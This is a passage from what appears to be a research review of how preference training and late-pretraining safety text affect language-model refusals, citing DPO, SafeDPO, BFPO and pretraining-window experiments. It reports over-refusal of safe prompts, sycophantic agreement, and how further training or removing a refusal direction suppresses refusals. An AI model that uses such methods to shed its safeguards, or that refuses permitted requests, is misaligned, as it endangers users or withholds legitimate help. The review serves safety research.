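In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) varied the model rather than the dataset, training three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They tested each model before SFT, after SFT on the chosen answers, and after either DPO or PPO. They did not measure refusals, but their experiment shows why tests at each stage are necessary.

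Two of the largest changes came mostly from SFT. The pretrained models agreed with fewer than 40% of stereotyped statements, while the final models agreed with more than 80%. Accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25% on average. Someone who compared only the pretrained and final models would wrongly attribute these changes to preference optimisation.

Toxicity rose slightly during SFT and then fell, with almost no net change. Li and colleagues traced both changes to the same dataset, in which an automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. In SFT the model picked up some of the toxicity in the chosen answers, whereas DPO and PPO trained it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones, which were more often toxic.

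The models also seemed to get better at ethics. They failed to recognise 56.8% of immoral acts as wrong before training and 40.3% after DPO. However, every act in the test was wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer when a model was asked whether an act went against morality. A model that had simply learned to say "yes" more often would therefore do better on this test and worse on the stereotype test, where "yes" counted as bias. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpful part of HH-RLHF makes models more likely to agree with users. The same tendency might make a model comply with harmful requests, but testing that would require a refusal benchmark.

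### Two sets of labels for the same answers

PKU-SafeRLHF records both which answer in a pair is more helpful and which is safer, so researchers can use it to isolate the effect of the labels. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on this data with SFT, then ran DPO from that checkpoint on versions of the same set of about 27,000 pairs.

Their own method, SafeDPO, starts with the helpfulness labels and corrects them using safety labels for each answer. It swaps the two answers if the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It can also require a larger margin between a safe answer and an unsafe one. GPT-5.1 judged each model's answers to the XSTest prompts.

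| Preference data | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer chosen | 14.5 | 0 |
| More helpful answer chosen, without pairs where that answer is unsafe | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| Safer answer chosen | 81.5 | 4.0 |
| SafeDPO | 100 | 12.4 |

The first and third models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same prompts and answers. Only the labels differed, yet the models' shares of harmless answers were 67 percentage points apart. Missing safety labels can therefore make a model much less safe when many of the prompts in the dataset are harmful, because the more helpful answer is often the more dangerous one. The effect should be smaller in a general dataset with few harmful prompts.

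Removing the pairs with unsafe chosen answers helped by only 12 points, far less than changing the labels. Filtering worked much better on Dolci, where it brought Llama's harmful answers back to the SFT level. Differences between the starting models may explain this. Llama had already learned to refuse most harmful requests, but human annotators gave Kim and colleagues' SFT model a safety score of only 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for SafeDPO. Filtering can protect refusals that a model already makes, but it gives the model few new examples.

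The SafeDPO model got a perfect score, but it also fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts. The comparison includes XSTest results for the models after DPO but not for the SFT model, so it doesn't show how many refusals each one lost.

### Mixing safety data with general data

Developers often add safety pairs to a general preference dataset in the hope of preserving refusals. Two experiments with such mixtures had opposite results.

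DPO can strengthen refusals when about half of the preference pairs reward them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started with a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned only on general instructions. They then trained it with DPO on 9,686 general pairs from AlpacaFarm and 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which one answer was safe and the other was not. The share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 57.9% to 12.6% on BeaverTails and from 91.4% to 2.6% on DataAdvisor. After training, it wrongly refused no more than 2.2% of harmless requests.

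The loss function also made a large difference here. The model trained with ORPO from the same checkpoint on the same mixture complied with 39.0% of the BeaverTails requests and 50.1% of the DataAdvisor ones.

In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) had much less success when they trained models based on Mistral-7B on an ordinary mixture of helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback and safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the share of harmless responses on AdvBench, the average share over four sets of prompts intended to draw out harmful text, and a measure of helpfulness from AlpacaEval.

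| Training | Harmless, AdvBench (%) | Harmless, four-test average (%) | Helpfulness (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | 20.2 | 62.9 | 11.0 |
| DPO on safety data | 100.0 | 96.9 | 4.3 |
| DPO on the mixture | 4.2 | 39.7 | 14.7 |
| IPO on the mixture | 88.7 | 89.8 | 13.2 |
| BFPO on the mixture | 98.7 | 95.2 | 13.3 |

The mixture produced the least safe model, even though it contained safety data. The first row needs some caution because it describes Zephyr, a public model trained on different SFT data. Zhang and colleagues included safety examples in their own SFT data, so the model in the third row should have had the safer start, which makes its poor result more surprising.

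Zhang and colleagues think the mixture made the model learn mainly from the helpfulness pairs. But the data cannot be the whole explanation, because identity preference optimisation (IPO) did far better with the same mixture. DPO keeps rewarding wider margins, while IPO sets a fixed target for the margin and penalises the model for exceeding it. That limit may have stopped the model from moving too far towards compliance.

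Zhang and colleagues' BFPO method also aims for fixed margins but sets them using safety labels. The target margin is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 if both answers are safe, −0.5 if both are unsafe and −1 if only the less helpful answer is safe, all multiplied by the same constant. A negative target trains the model to favour the less helpful answer.

Two differences might explain why DPO worked for Janiak and colleagues but not for Zhang and colleagues. Janiak and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose the safer answer in each safety pair, which could still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, one tenth of the value Janiak and colleagues used, so their DPO model was freer to move away from its starting point. Neither group tested these differences separately, and the base models and general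 data also differed.

### Safety training that survived helpfulness training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that 84% of the gain from safety training remained after helpfulness training. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo the safe behaviour, as it often does in chat models.

The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools, such as a medical records system. One language model generates the tools' responses, and another scores the finished attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models and model variants, 3,888 in all. Pairs of attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points became the preference data, with 10,000 to 13,500 pairs for each goal.

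Plaut trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. All four had already received safety training from their developers, but they did poorly on ToolEmu because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them for safety with DPO, and then for helpfulness. For comparison, Plaut trained other copies for only one of these goals, or for both in the reverse order.

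The measure of persistence is

$$\text{Persist}(S,\beta) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

$\text{Safety}(S)$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $\text{Safety}(H)$ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and $\text{Safety}(S,H)$ is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. All three models use the same $\beta$. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one trained only for helpfulness.

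Average persistence was 0.84 with both $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Values ranged from 0.64 for NeMo to 1.05 for Qwen, both with $\beta = 0.1$. Plaut attributes values above 1 to noise. Helpfulness hardly persisted when safety training came second, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

Plaut tested the models on tasks they had not trained on, repeated every run with three seeds, and scored each model with a different evaluator from the one that had labelled its training data. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages are 0.79 to 0.90 and 0.76 to 0.94.

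Refusal rates can still fall noticeably when persistence is high. Suppose a chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests after safety training and would refuse 10% after helpfulness training alone. With a persistence of 0.84, it would end up refusing about 77%, an erosion of 13 points.

Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety also generally lost more helpfulness (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both goals at once gave a result on the same line, even though the data included attempts by models such as GPT-5.1 that did well on both.

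### Why safe tool use differs from refusal

Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate requests that can go wrong if handled carelessly. In one, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen guessed a dose and updated the record. After the training, it asked the user for the dose. In another, the user asks the model to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

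A flat refusal usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. A model that explains what is missing and offers clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and one that checks the facts before acting can score 3 for both.

The scoring may help explain why safety persisted. Because each pair needed a gap of at least 2 points, the rejected attempt in a helpfulness pair always scored 0 or 1 for helpfulness. A cautious attempt that scored 2 could be chosen but never rejected, so helpfulness training did little to directly penalise asking first. Safety training did directly penalise reckless actions, which could explain why helpfulness persisted so poorly. In a chat dataset where compliant answers beat refusals, DPO directly penalises the refusals, so they may be easier to lose.

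The choice of reference model may also matter. Before the second stage, Plaut replaced the original reference model with the safety-trained checkpoint, so DPO discouraged large departures from safe behaviour. Ordinary chat training similarly uses the SFT checkpoint as the reference. If Plaut had kept the original model as the reference, DPO would have pulled the model back towards its earlier, less safe behaviour.

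Plaut argues that the reference model cannot explain the result, because safety training changed the models much more under the same kind of restraint. The restraint therefore allows large changes, but it could still have contributed to the persistence. Repeating the helpfulness stage with the original reference model would show how much it contributed.

Plaut acknowledges several other limits. The experiment covers one benchmark, one training algorithm and four models well short of the state of the art. It also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, although training with more added parameters gave similar results. The joint training on safety and helpfulness used at most 3,580 pairs, which may be why it did not produce a better balance between the two.

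The most serious limitation is that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, in which case most of the safety gain would have survived even if it was fragile. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out, and presents the result as evidence about a different setting from chat, not as a contradiction of earlier work.

### Which differences the experiments separate

Only some of these comparisons change one feature of the preference data at a time.

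| Feature | Closest comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Kim and colleagues: helpfulness or safety labels on the same pairs | 14.5% or 81.5% harmless answers | Nothing else in the data |
| Number of pairs | Ivison and colleagues: three datasets at full size or cut to 60,908 pairs | Safety score moved by at most 0.6 points | Nothing else, but none of these datasets lowered safety |
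| Quality of answers | Ivison and colleagues: UltraFeedback answers from strong, middling or weak models | 90.1, 91.5 or 90.4 | Possibly the prompts |
| Source of prompts | Ivison and colleagues: parts of UltraFeedback | 87.5 to 92.2 | Number of pairs, from 811 to about 21,000 |
| Human or AI judge | Ivison and colleagues: AlpacaFarm labels | 90.7 or 89.5 | Twice as many pairs with AI labels |
| Arena or UltraFeedback | Ivison and colleagues | 58.1 and 67.3, or about 92 | Prompts, answers, judge and number of pairs |

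The labels have the clearest effect, but the evidence for this comes from a dataset about harmful subjects. The large gap between Arena and UltraFeedback matters more for ordinary chat training, and its cause is still uncertain. Size and answer quality seem unlikely causes because neither made much difference elsewhere, but the researchers did not vary them within the Arena data. The votes are a more likely cause, especially since flipping 1,000 Arena labels made a reward model much better at recognising safe answers. Running DPO on the same Arena pairs with human labels and with GPT-4's would show how much of the loss of safety comes from the votes and how much from the prompts and answers.

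## An experiment that changes only the last text seen in pretraining

The runs on Dolci showed that DPO on the same preference data reduces refusals more in some models than in others, but those models differ in too many ways to tell why. Lu and colleagues started from copies of one partly trained model and changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They tried web text, safety text and four other kinds of text, and also varied the position and amount of the safety text.

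### Six copies of one checkpoint

The experiment starts from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B saved very early in pretraining, after 49 billion of about 4 trillion tokens. The 500-million-token window adds about 1% to those 49 billion. Lu and colleagues chose this share partly because of *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), in which mixing 1–2% of specialised text into pretraining changed the results of later fine-tuning.

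| Final window | Contents | Distinct tokens available | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Web pages from FineWeb-Edu | 16.7 billion | Part of one |
| Filtered web text | Web pages from DCLM, which uses a different quality filter | 635 million | Part of one |
| Normative text | Prose about how AI models should behave, from sources such as OpenAI's Model Spec, writing on AI alignment and surveys of people's values | 396 million | 1.26 |
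| Safety text | Harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of the drafts | 219 million | 2.3 |
| Mathematics | Mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath | 440 million | 1.14 |
| Synthetic educational text | Machine-written teaching material from Cosmopedia | 1.05 billion | Part of one |

The safety text draws on several datasets, including BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, so it overlaps with the BeaverTails test. Of the 1,000 prompts in that test, 196 also appear in the safety text's sources, 185 of them word for word. Lu and colleagues excluded the overlapping prompts from their main results. Only two AdvBench prompts and three XSTest prompts overlap with the safety text.

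Every copy then received the same 100,000 SFT examples, including safety examples, so differences in the window should not change what the model learns about refusing at this stage. DPO used 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs over 469 steps, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The researchers repeated SFT and DPO with three seeds but did not repeat the window training.

After SFT, the safety-text model refused harmful requests slightly less often than the web-text model. It did not differ significantly from any of the other five copies, although an analysis of variance across all six gave F = 3.3, just past the usual significance threshold.

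The copies also had similar scores on tests of general ability, but the MMLU scores are weak evidence that their abilities were similar. MMLU is a knowledge test with four options per question, and the safety-text model scored 24.8%, about what guessing would give. Two models that were both guessing would get similar scores even if their abilities differed. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, is more informative because the safety-text model scored 51.4%, about twice the rate for guessing.

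### Refusals lost on each test set

Lu and colleagues also ran SFT and DPO directly on the 49-billion-token checkpoint, with no added window. The table gives refusal erosion in percentage points.

| Test set | No added window | Web text | Safety text | Protection (web minus safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
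| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety-text model's refusal rate fell least on every test set, but about two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest. After DPO, the web-text model refused about 104 fewer of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and the safety-text model about 71 fewer. The average gives these 200 prompts as much weight as the 520 in AdvBench. If every prompt counted equally, protection would be about 6 points instead of 8.2. XSTest's unsafe prompts are also worded much like harmless ones, and the safety-text model refused more harmless requests in a separate test, so some of the XSTest gap may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

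Any extra pretraining seems to help a little. The model without a window lost 5.6 points more than the web-text model, and 13.8 more than the safety-text model. Comparing safety text with web text is the stricter test because it removes the benefit of training for longer.

The safety text slightly reduced general ability. After DPO, the safety-text model averaged 40.2% on four tests, compared with 41.1% for the web-text model. The largest gap was 1.3 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The drop was already present after SFT and DPO did not add to it, so it came from the pretraining window.

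### The other four windows

Filtered web text and mathematics did not protect refusals. The filtered web text was a control, and its result rules out the idea that any well-chosen text near the end of pretraining would work. Normative text, which describes how an AI model should behave, had almost no overall effect. It helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest, but on BeaverTails the model trained on it lost more refusals than the web-text model.

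Synthetic educational text also protected refusals, strongly on XSTest, somewhat on BeaverTails and weakly on AdvBench. After DPO, the safety-text model refused significantly more harmful requests than the models trained on web text, filtered web text, normative text or mathematics ($p$-values from 0.002 to 0.018), but its refusals did not differ significantly from those of the model trained on synthetic educational text ($p = 0.59$).

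Three seeds are too few to show that those two windows work equally well, but the result makes it harder to attribute the protection to safety content alone. A good explanation would have to account for why some teaching material unrelated to safety also gave protection, and why prose about AI behaviour gave so little.

### Safety text first or last

To test whether the position of the safety text matters, Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on a billion extra tokens each, half safety text and half filtered web text. One copy received the safety text last and the other received it first.

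| Test set | Erosion, safety text last | Erosion, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

This is some of the best evidence in the study because both copies saw the same text in the same amounts, so neither the content nor the length of training can explain the 15-point gap. Half a billion tokens of ordinary web pages erased the benefit for the copy that saw safety text first, which lost at least as many refusals as the web-text model in the main experiment.

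It is puzzling that SFT did not also erase what the model had learned from the safety text, since SFT comes after that text too. One possible explanation is SFT's lower learning rate ($2\times10^{-5}$, against $7.45\times10^{-5}$ for the window). Another is that the SFT data included refusals, which may have reinforced that learning. Removing the safety examples from SFT would test the second explanation, though the models might then refuse too rarely for erosion to be worth measuring.

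If the order test's result holds at a larger scale, safety text placed before Olmo 3's midtraining and long-document stages would probably do little for later refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead tests how early to start adding safety data that then continues through the rest of pretraining. Its finding that an early start does not harm general ability is compatible with the order test, because its models are still trained on safety data at the end.

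### One pass through the safety text

The safety-text model was trained on 2.3 passes of its corpus, so repetition might have protected its refusals. Lu and colleagues trained another copy on a single pass of 219 million tokens and repeated the comparison. The results differ slightly from the main ones because they come from a separate set of runs.

| Test set | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text, 2.3 passes | Erosion, safety text, one pass |
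|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| BeaverTails | 35.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

One pass gave 8.3 of the 9.1 points of average protection, with less than half the tokens. The second pass therefore added little, and repetition is not the main cause.

### How large the window has to be

The protection shrinks when the same window follows more pretraining. Lu and colleagues added the 500-million-token windows to later OLMo-2-1B checkpoints, and also tried smaller windows at the original checkpoint. These figures include the overlapping BeaverTails prompts, so the first is 9.1 rather than 8.2.

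| Pretraining before the window | Window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | Clearly positive |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | Near zero |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the relative size of the window determines the protection. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In the first three rows, the model becomes more thoroughly trained as the relative size falls. In the last two, the window also shrinks in absolute terms. The 3.0-point figure at 504 billion tokens has a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so the true figure could be zero or as high as at the first checkpoint.

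More pretraining can also change how a model responds to later training for reasons other than the last text it saw. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that an OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests after instruction tuning than one pretrained on less text. The early and late checkpoints also come from very different points in the learning-rate schedule. OLMo-2-1B's learning rate stays nearly constant early in pretraining and then falls along a cosine curve, according to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025).

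A 5-billion-token window at the 504-billion-token checkpoint would help separate these explanations. If protection depends on the window's relative size, it should return to about 9 points. The same test at 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text, or more than 180 passes through the existing corpus. Using more safety text might also fail to make up for introducing it late. In experiments with code, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that specialised text introduced late worked best as a small share of the mixture, and that increasing the share did not compensate for the delay.

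At 4 trillion tokens, the web-text and safety-text models still refused 99.7% and 99.9% of AdvBench prompts after DPO. There was almost no erosion to protect against, which can explain why the safety text showed no protective effect on that test set. The same explanation doesn't work for the other test sets, where scores were well below 100% and the safety-text model still did no better than the web-text model. It scored 69.9% against 70.9% on BeaverTails, and 80.7% against 84.7% on XSTest.

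These final rates also suggest that DPO erodes refusals less in a fully pretrained model. The web-text model at 4 trillion tokens refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, averaged over the three test sets. It therefore lost at most about 15 points, less than half the loss of its counterpart at 49 billion tokens. The released OLMo 2 1B model also lost little of its safety score in DPO, though its preference data and tests were different. A 500-million-token window of safety text would therefore probably bring little benefit to a developer with a fully pretrained model.

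### A second model family

Lu and colleagues also found the protection in Pythia-1B, a model from an older family, when they added the web-text and safety-text windows after about 50 billion tokens. The web-text model's refusal rate fell by 10.0 points on AdvBench, 32.7 on BeaverTails and 33.2 on XSTest. The safety-text model's refusal rate rose by 0.3 points on AdvBench and fell by 11.6 on BeaverTails and 20.2 on XSTest. On average, the safety text reduced the loss by 14.8 points.

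The safety-text model's lower starting point in Pythia came mainly from BeaverTails, where it also had the greatest protection. It may have lost less there because it started lower. Without BeaverTails, the protection is still about 12 points, so the lower start cannot explain the whole result.

The safety text gives the most protection on XSTest in OLMo but on BeaverTails in Pythia, so it is hard to say which kind of request it helps with most. In both families, Lu and colleagues tested only models with about a billion parameters. In OLMo, lowering the DPO learning rate to $2\times10^{-7}$ reduced erosion in both models, but the gap between them remained. It also remained when Chatbot Arena votes replaced UltraFeedback.

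### Arithmetic training also removes refusals

Lu and colleagues then replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A program checks whether each answer is correct, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its SFT checkpoint.

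In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. In the other, Countdown, it had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Each task had 4,000 training questions and 400 test questions.

| Task | Final accuracy, web text / safety text (%) | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | 59.4 / 58.7 | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
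| Countdown | 40.0 / 39.8 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

The two models learned arithmetic equally well, but the safety-text model kept more of its refusals. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside safety. Models with and without early exposure to a music dataset performed about equally after training on it, but often differed substantially after another stage of training on different data.

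The erosion in the web-text model may be the more important result for the study of preference data. Arithmetic questions contain no harmful requests, refusals or preference labels, but training on them still lowered the model's refusal rate by 17 or 18 points. Some of the erosion under UltraFeedback could therefore be a side effect of further training of any kind, in which case it would appear with any preference dataset. Running DPO on UltraFeedback with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random would help estimate how much. The refusal rate also doesn't show what the models did instead of refusing, and a model fresh from arithmetic training might answer a harmful request with something useless rather than dangerous.

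### Did DPO change the safety-text model less?

The safety-text model might have kept its refusals only because DPO hardly changed it. Lu and colleagues checked this in several ways. The first two rows below come from one seed, and the last two come from three seeds.

| Change during DPO | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, relative to their size ($\times 10^{-3}$) | 1.667 | 1.668 |
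| Hidden states on harmful prompts ($\times 10^{-2}$) | 1.87 | 1.92 |
| Log-probabilities of held-out UltraFeedback answers ($\times 10^{-2}$) | 10.58 | 9.87 |
| Approximate KL divergence on the same answers ($\times 10^{-2}$) | 1.62 | 1.46 |

DPO moved the models' parameters equally far, which rules out that it barely updated the safety-text model. But this distance doesn't reliably show how much the models' behaviour changed, because an optimiser such as Adam tends to move parameters about equally far in two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps, whatever the models learn.

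Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which measures of a model's change predict how much it forgets. They trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the parameter change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured the change. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digit task explained 96% in this network, and the same measure explained 71% in language models.

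By that better measure, DPO did change the safety-text model less. Its approximate KL divergence was about 10% lower than the web-text model's, while its erosion was about 25% lower. The smaller change in outputs could therefore explain part of the difference in erosion. How much it explains is uncertain, because *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting.

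Lu and colleagues saved many checkpoints during DPO, so they could test this with little extra work. They could take the web-text model's checkpoint at which the KL divergence had reached 1.46, the safety-text model's final value, and compare its refusal rate with that of the final safety-text model. Any remaining gap would have to come from something other than the overall change in outputs.

### Refusal directions and refusal wording

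Lu and colleagues also measured the models' hidden states along a refusal direction, similar to the one Bhalla and colleagues used to score preference pairs. The measurements did not cleanly separate the safety-text model from the web-text model.

A single direction may be too narrow a test. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites an influential early finding that removing one direction from a model's hidden states suppresses its refusals. Later studies it reviews found families of directions that can control refusal, and found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports this separation in models including GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, where the two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.16). Training on hundreds of millions of tokens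 about harmful scenarios might have changed how the model recognises harm, and a probe for refusal could miss that change.

To check whether the safety text had instead given the model extra practice with refusal phrases, Lu and colleagues searched 4,000 documents from each window for five kinds of keywords. Explicit refusal phrases were more common in the normative text than in the safety text, but the normative text gave no consistent protection. The safety text stood out for its harmful topics and its criticism of unsafe answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals grounded in this kind of reasoning are harder to remove than stock phrases.

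The keyword counts are evidence against simple imitation, but weaker evidence that reasoning plays a role, because the six windows differ in many other ways and the synthetic educational text also gave some protection. Training one copy of the model on the harmful scenarios without the critiques, and another on the critiques without the unsafe drafts, would show which parts of the safety text matter.

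Another possibility is that the safety text taught the model to treat harmful requests as more distinct from ordinary ones. Ren and Sutherland's formula implies that training on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs would then change the model's responses to harmful requests less. This explanation would also fit the arithmetic results. Researchers could test it by measuring how similar the hidden states for harmful and ordinary prompts are in each of the two SFT checkpoints.

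There is no sign that the safety text changed the model's values in general. When Lu and colleagues tested the six models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the ranking changed with the scoring method. Tests of personality and values showed no consistent pattern either.

### What a preference accuracy of 50% means

It is unclear how much the models learned from UltraFeedback. On preference pairs that Lu and colleagues kept out of training, the web-text model had a preference accuracy of 49.3% after DPO and the safety-text model 50.0%, the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues do not define this measure, and there are two common definitions:

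- **Reward accuracy** is the share of pairs in which $h_\theta(x,y_c) > h_\theta(x,y_r)$, meaning that training raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. TRL, the software library that Lu and colleagues used for DPO, records this during training, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.
- **Ranking accuracy** is the share of pairs in which $\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) > \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$, meaning that the trained model assigns the chosen answer a higher probability outright.

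A reward accuracy of 50% would mean that DPO had taught the models nothing about which new answers the judge would prefer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of loss to train six other models of this size and larger (1 to 8 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback. Those models averaged 64.6% reward accuracy on its test set.

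A ranking accuracy of 50% would be unremarkable, because Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most preference-trained models scored below 60%. On one dataset, a Tulu 2 model scored 42%, or 53% after a correction for length. Length affects the score because chosen answers are often longer, and a longer text usually has a lower total probability. DPO also rarely reverses a ranking. When Chen and colleagues used it to train a Pythia model on HH-RLHF, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong rankings when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest.

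The ranking definition seems more likely. The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew on average in both of Lu and colleagues' models, and slightly more in the safety-text model. That could happen with a reward accuracy of 50%, but only if the margins that grew changed by more than the margins that shrank. Under either definition, the safety-text model learned the preferences at least as well as the web-text model, so a failure to learn them does not explain why it kept its refusals.

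Even so, the DPO stage may have been too gentle to represent normal practice. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3 with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The grid they used for every size covered learning rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.04, so every setting in it allows larger changes to the model than Lu and colleagues' settings did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on a chat rating scale, and the worst left the model below its SFT checkpoint. The best settings also differed between preference datasets.

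Lu and colleagues reported the same direction of effect at two learning rates, but the second rate was lower than the first. DPO strong enough to noticeably improve a model's answers would probably remove more refusals, and their results do not show whether the safety-text model would then keep its advantage.

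## Other experiments on pretraining text and later training

Other researchers have studied related questions in models with 135 million to 110 billion parameters. Of the two experiments most similar to the one by Lu and colleagues, one found that safety text in pretraining limited the damage from later training, and the other found no clear protection. Most of the rest measured something other than refusals, such as answers to ethical dilemmas or how well a model predicts music notation.

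### Harmful requests after mathematics training

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They rewrote the harmful pages in three ways:

- They rephrased pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that the text explained the danger, for example as a parent answering a child's questions.
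- They turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and gives reasons.
- They rewrote those dialogues as articles with a moral lesson.

The rephrased pages alone totalled more than 100 billion tokens, far more than Lu and colleagues' 500-million-token window. The new text was also present from the start of pretraining.

Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and finally SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows each model's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it complied with) after that last stage.

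| Pretraining text | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited web text | 38.8 |
| Safest pages only | 43.8 |
| Safest pages and rephrased pages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral articles | 20.0 |

Pretraining on the full set of rewritten text roughly halved the attack success rate. Simply removing harmful pages made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise harmful material.

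The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, and the moral articles lowered it by a further 5.1. Practice at refusing may therefore matter more than Lu and colleagues' keyword counts suggest. However, the dialogues also gave reasons, and the effect of each type of text could depend on the order in which the researchers added them.

Maini and colleagues also inserted tags into unsafe passages during pretraining so that a decoding method could use them to discard risky continuations. This brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tags only during instruction tuning.

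It is less clear how closely the models matched before the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues describe all the attack success rates before it as near zero, but they also say that the standard model's rate then nearly quadrupled, which implies a starting rate of around 10%. If the other models started lower, part of the final gap existed before the mathematics training. Even models that score near zero can differ in how easily they would start to comply with harmful requests.

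### No clear protection after chemistry training

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short comments to about 10% of its pretraining documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant reacts to the document in the first person and cites a written set of values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The comments totalled about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mix for a 3-billion-parameter model.

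After SFT, the models complied with about 2% of direct harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised compliance to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining had no clear advantage.

This is the strongest evidence against a general protective effect, because the models started level on the same test and all received the same later training. It does not directly contradict Lu and colleagues, though. The chemistry training was so harsh that the models could no longer answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and milder training might have left a difference between them. The comments also differ from Lu and colleagues' safety text, which contained unsafe drafts and their corrections.

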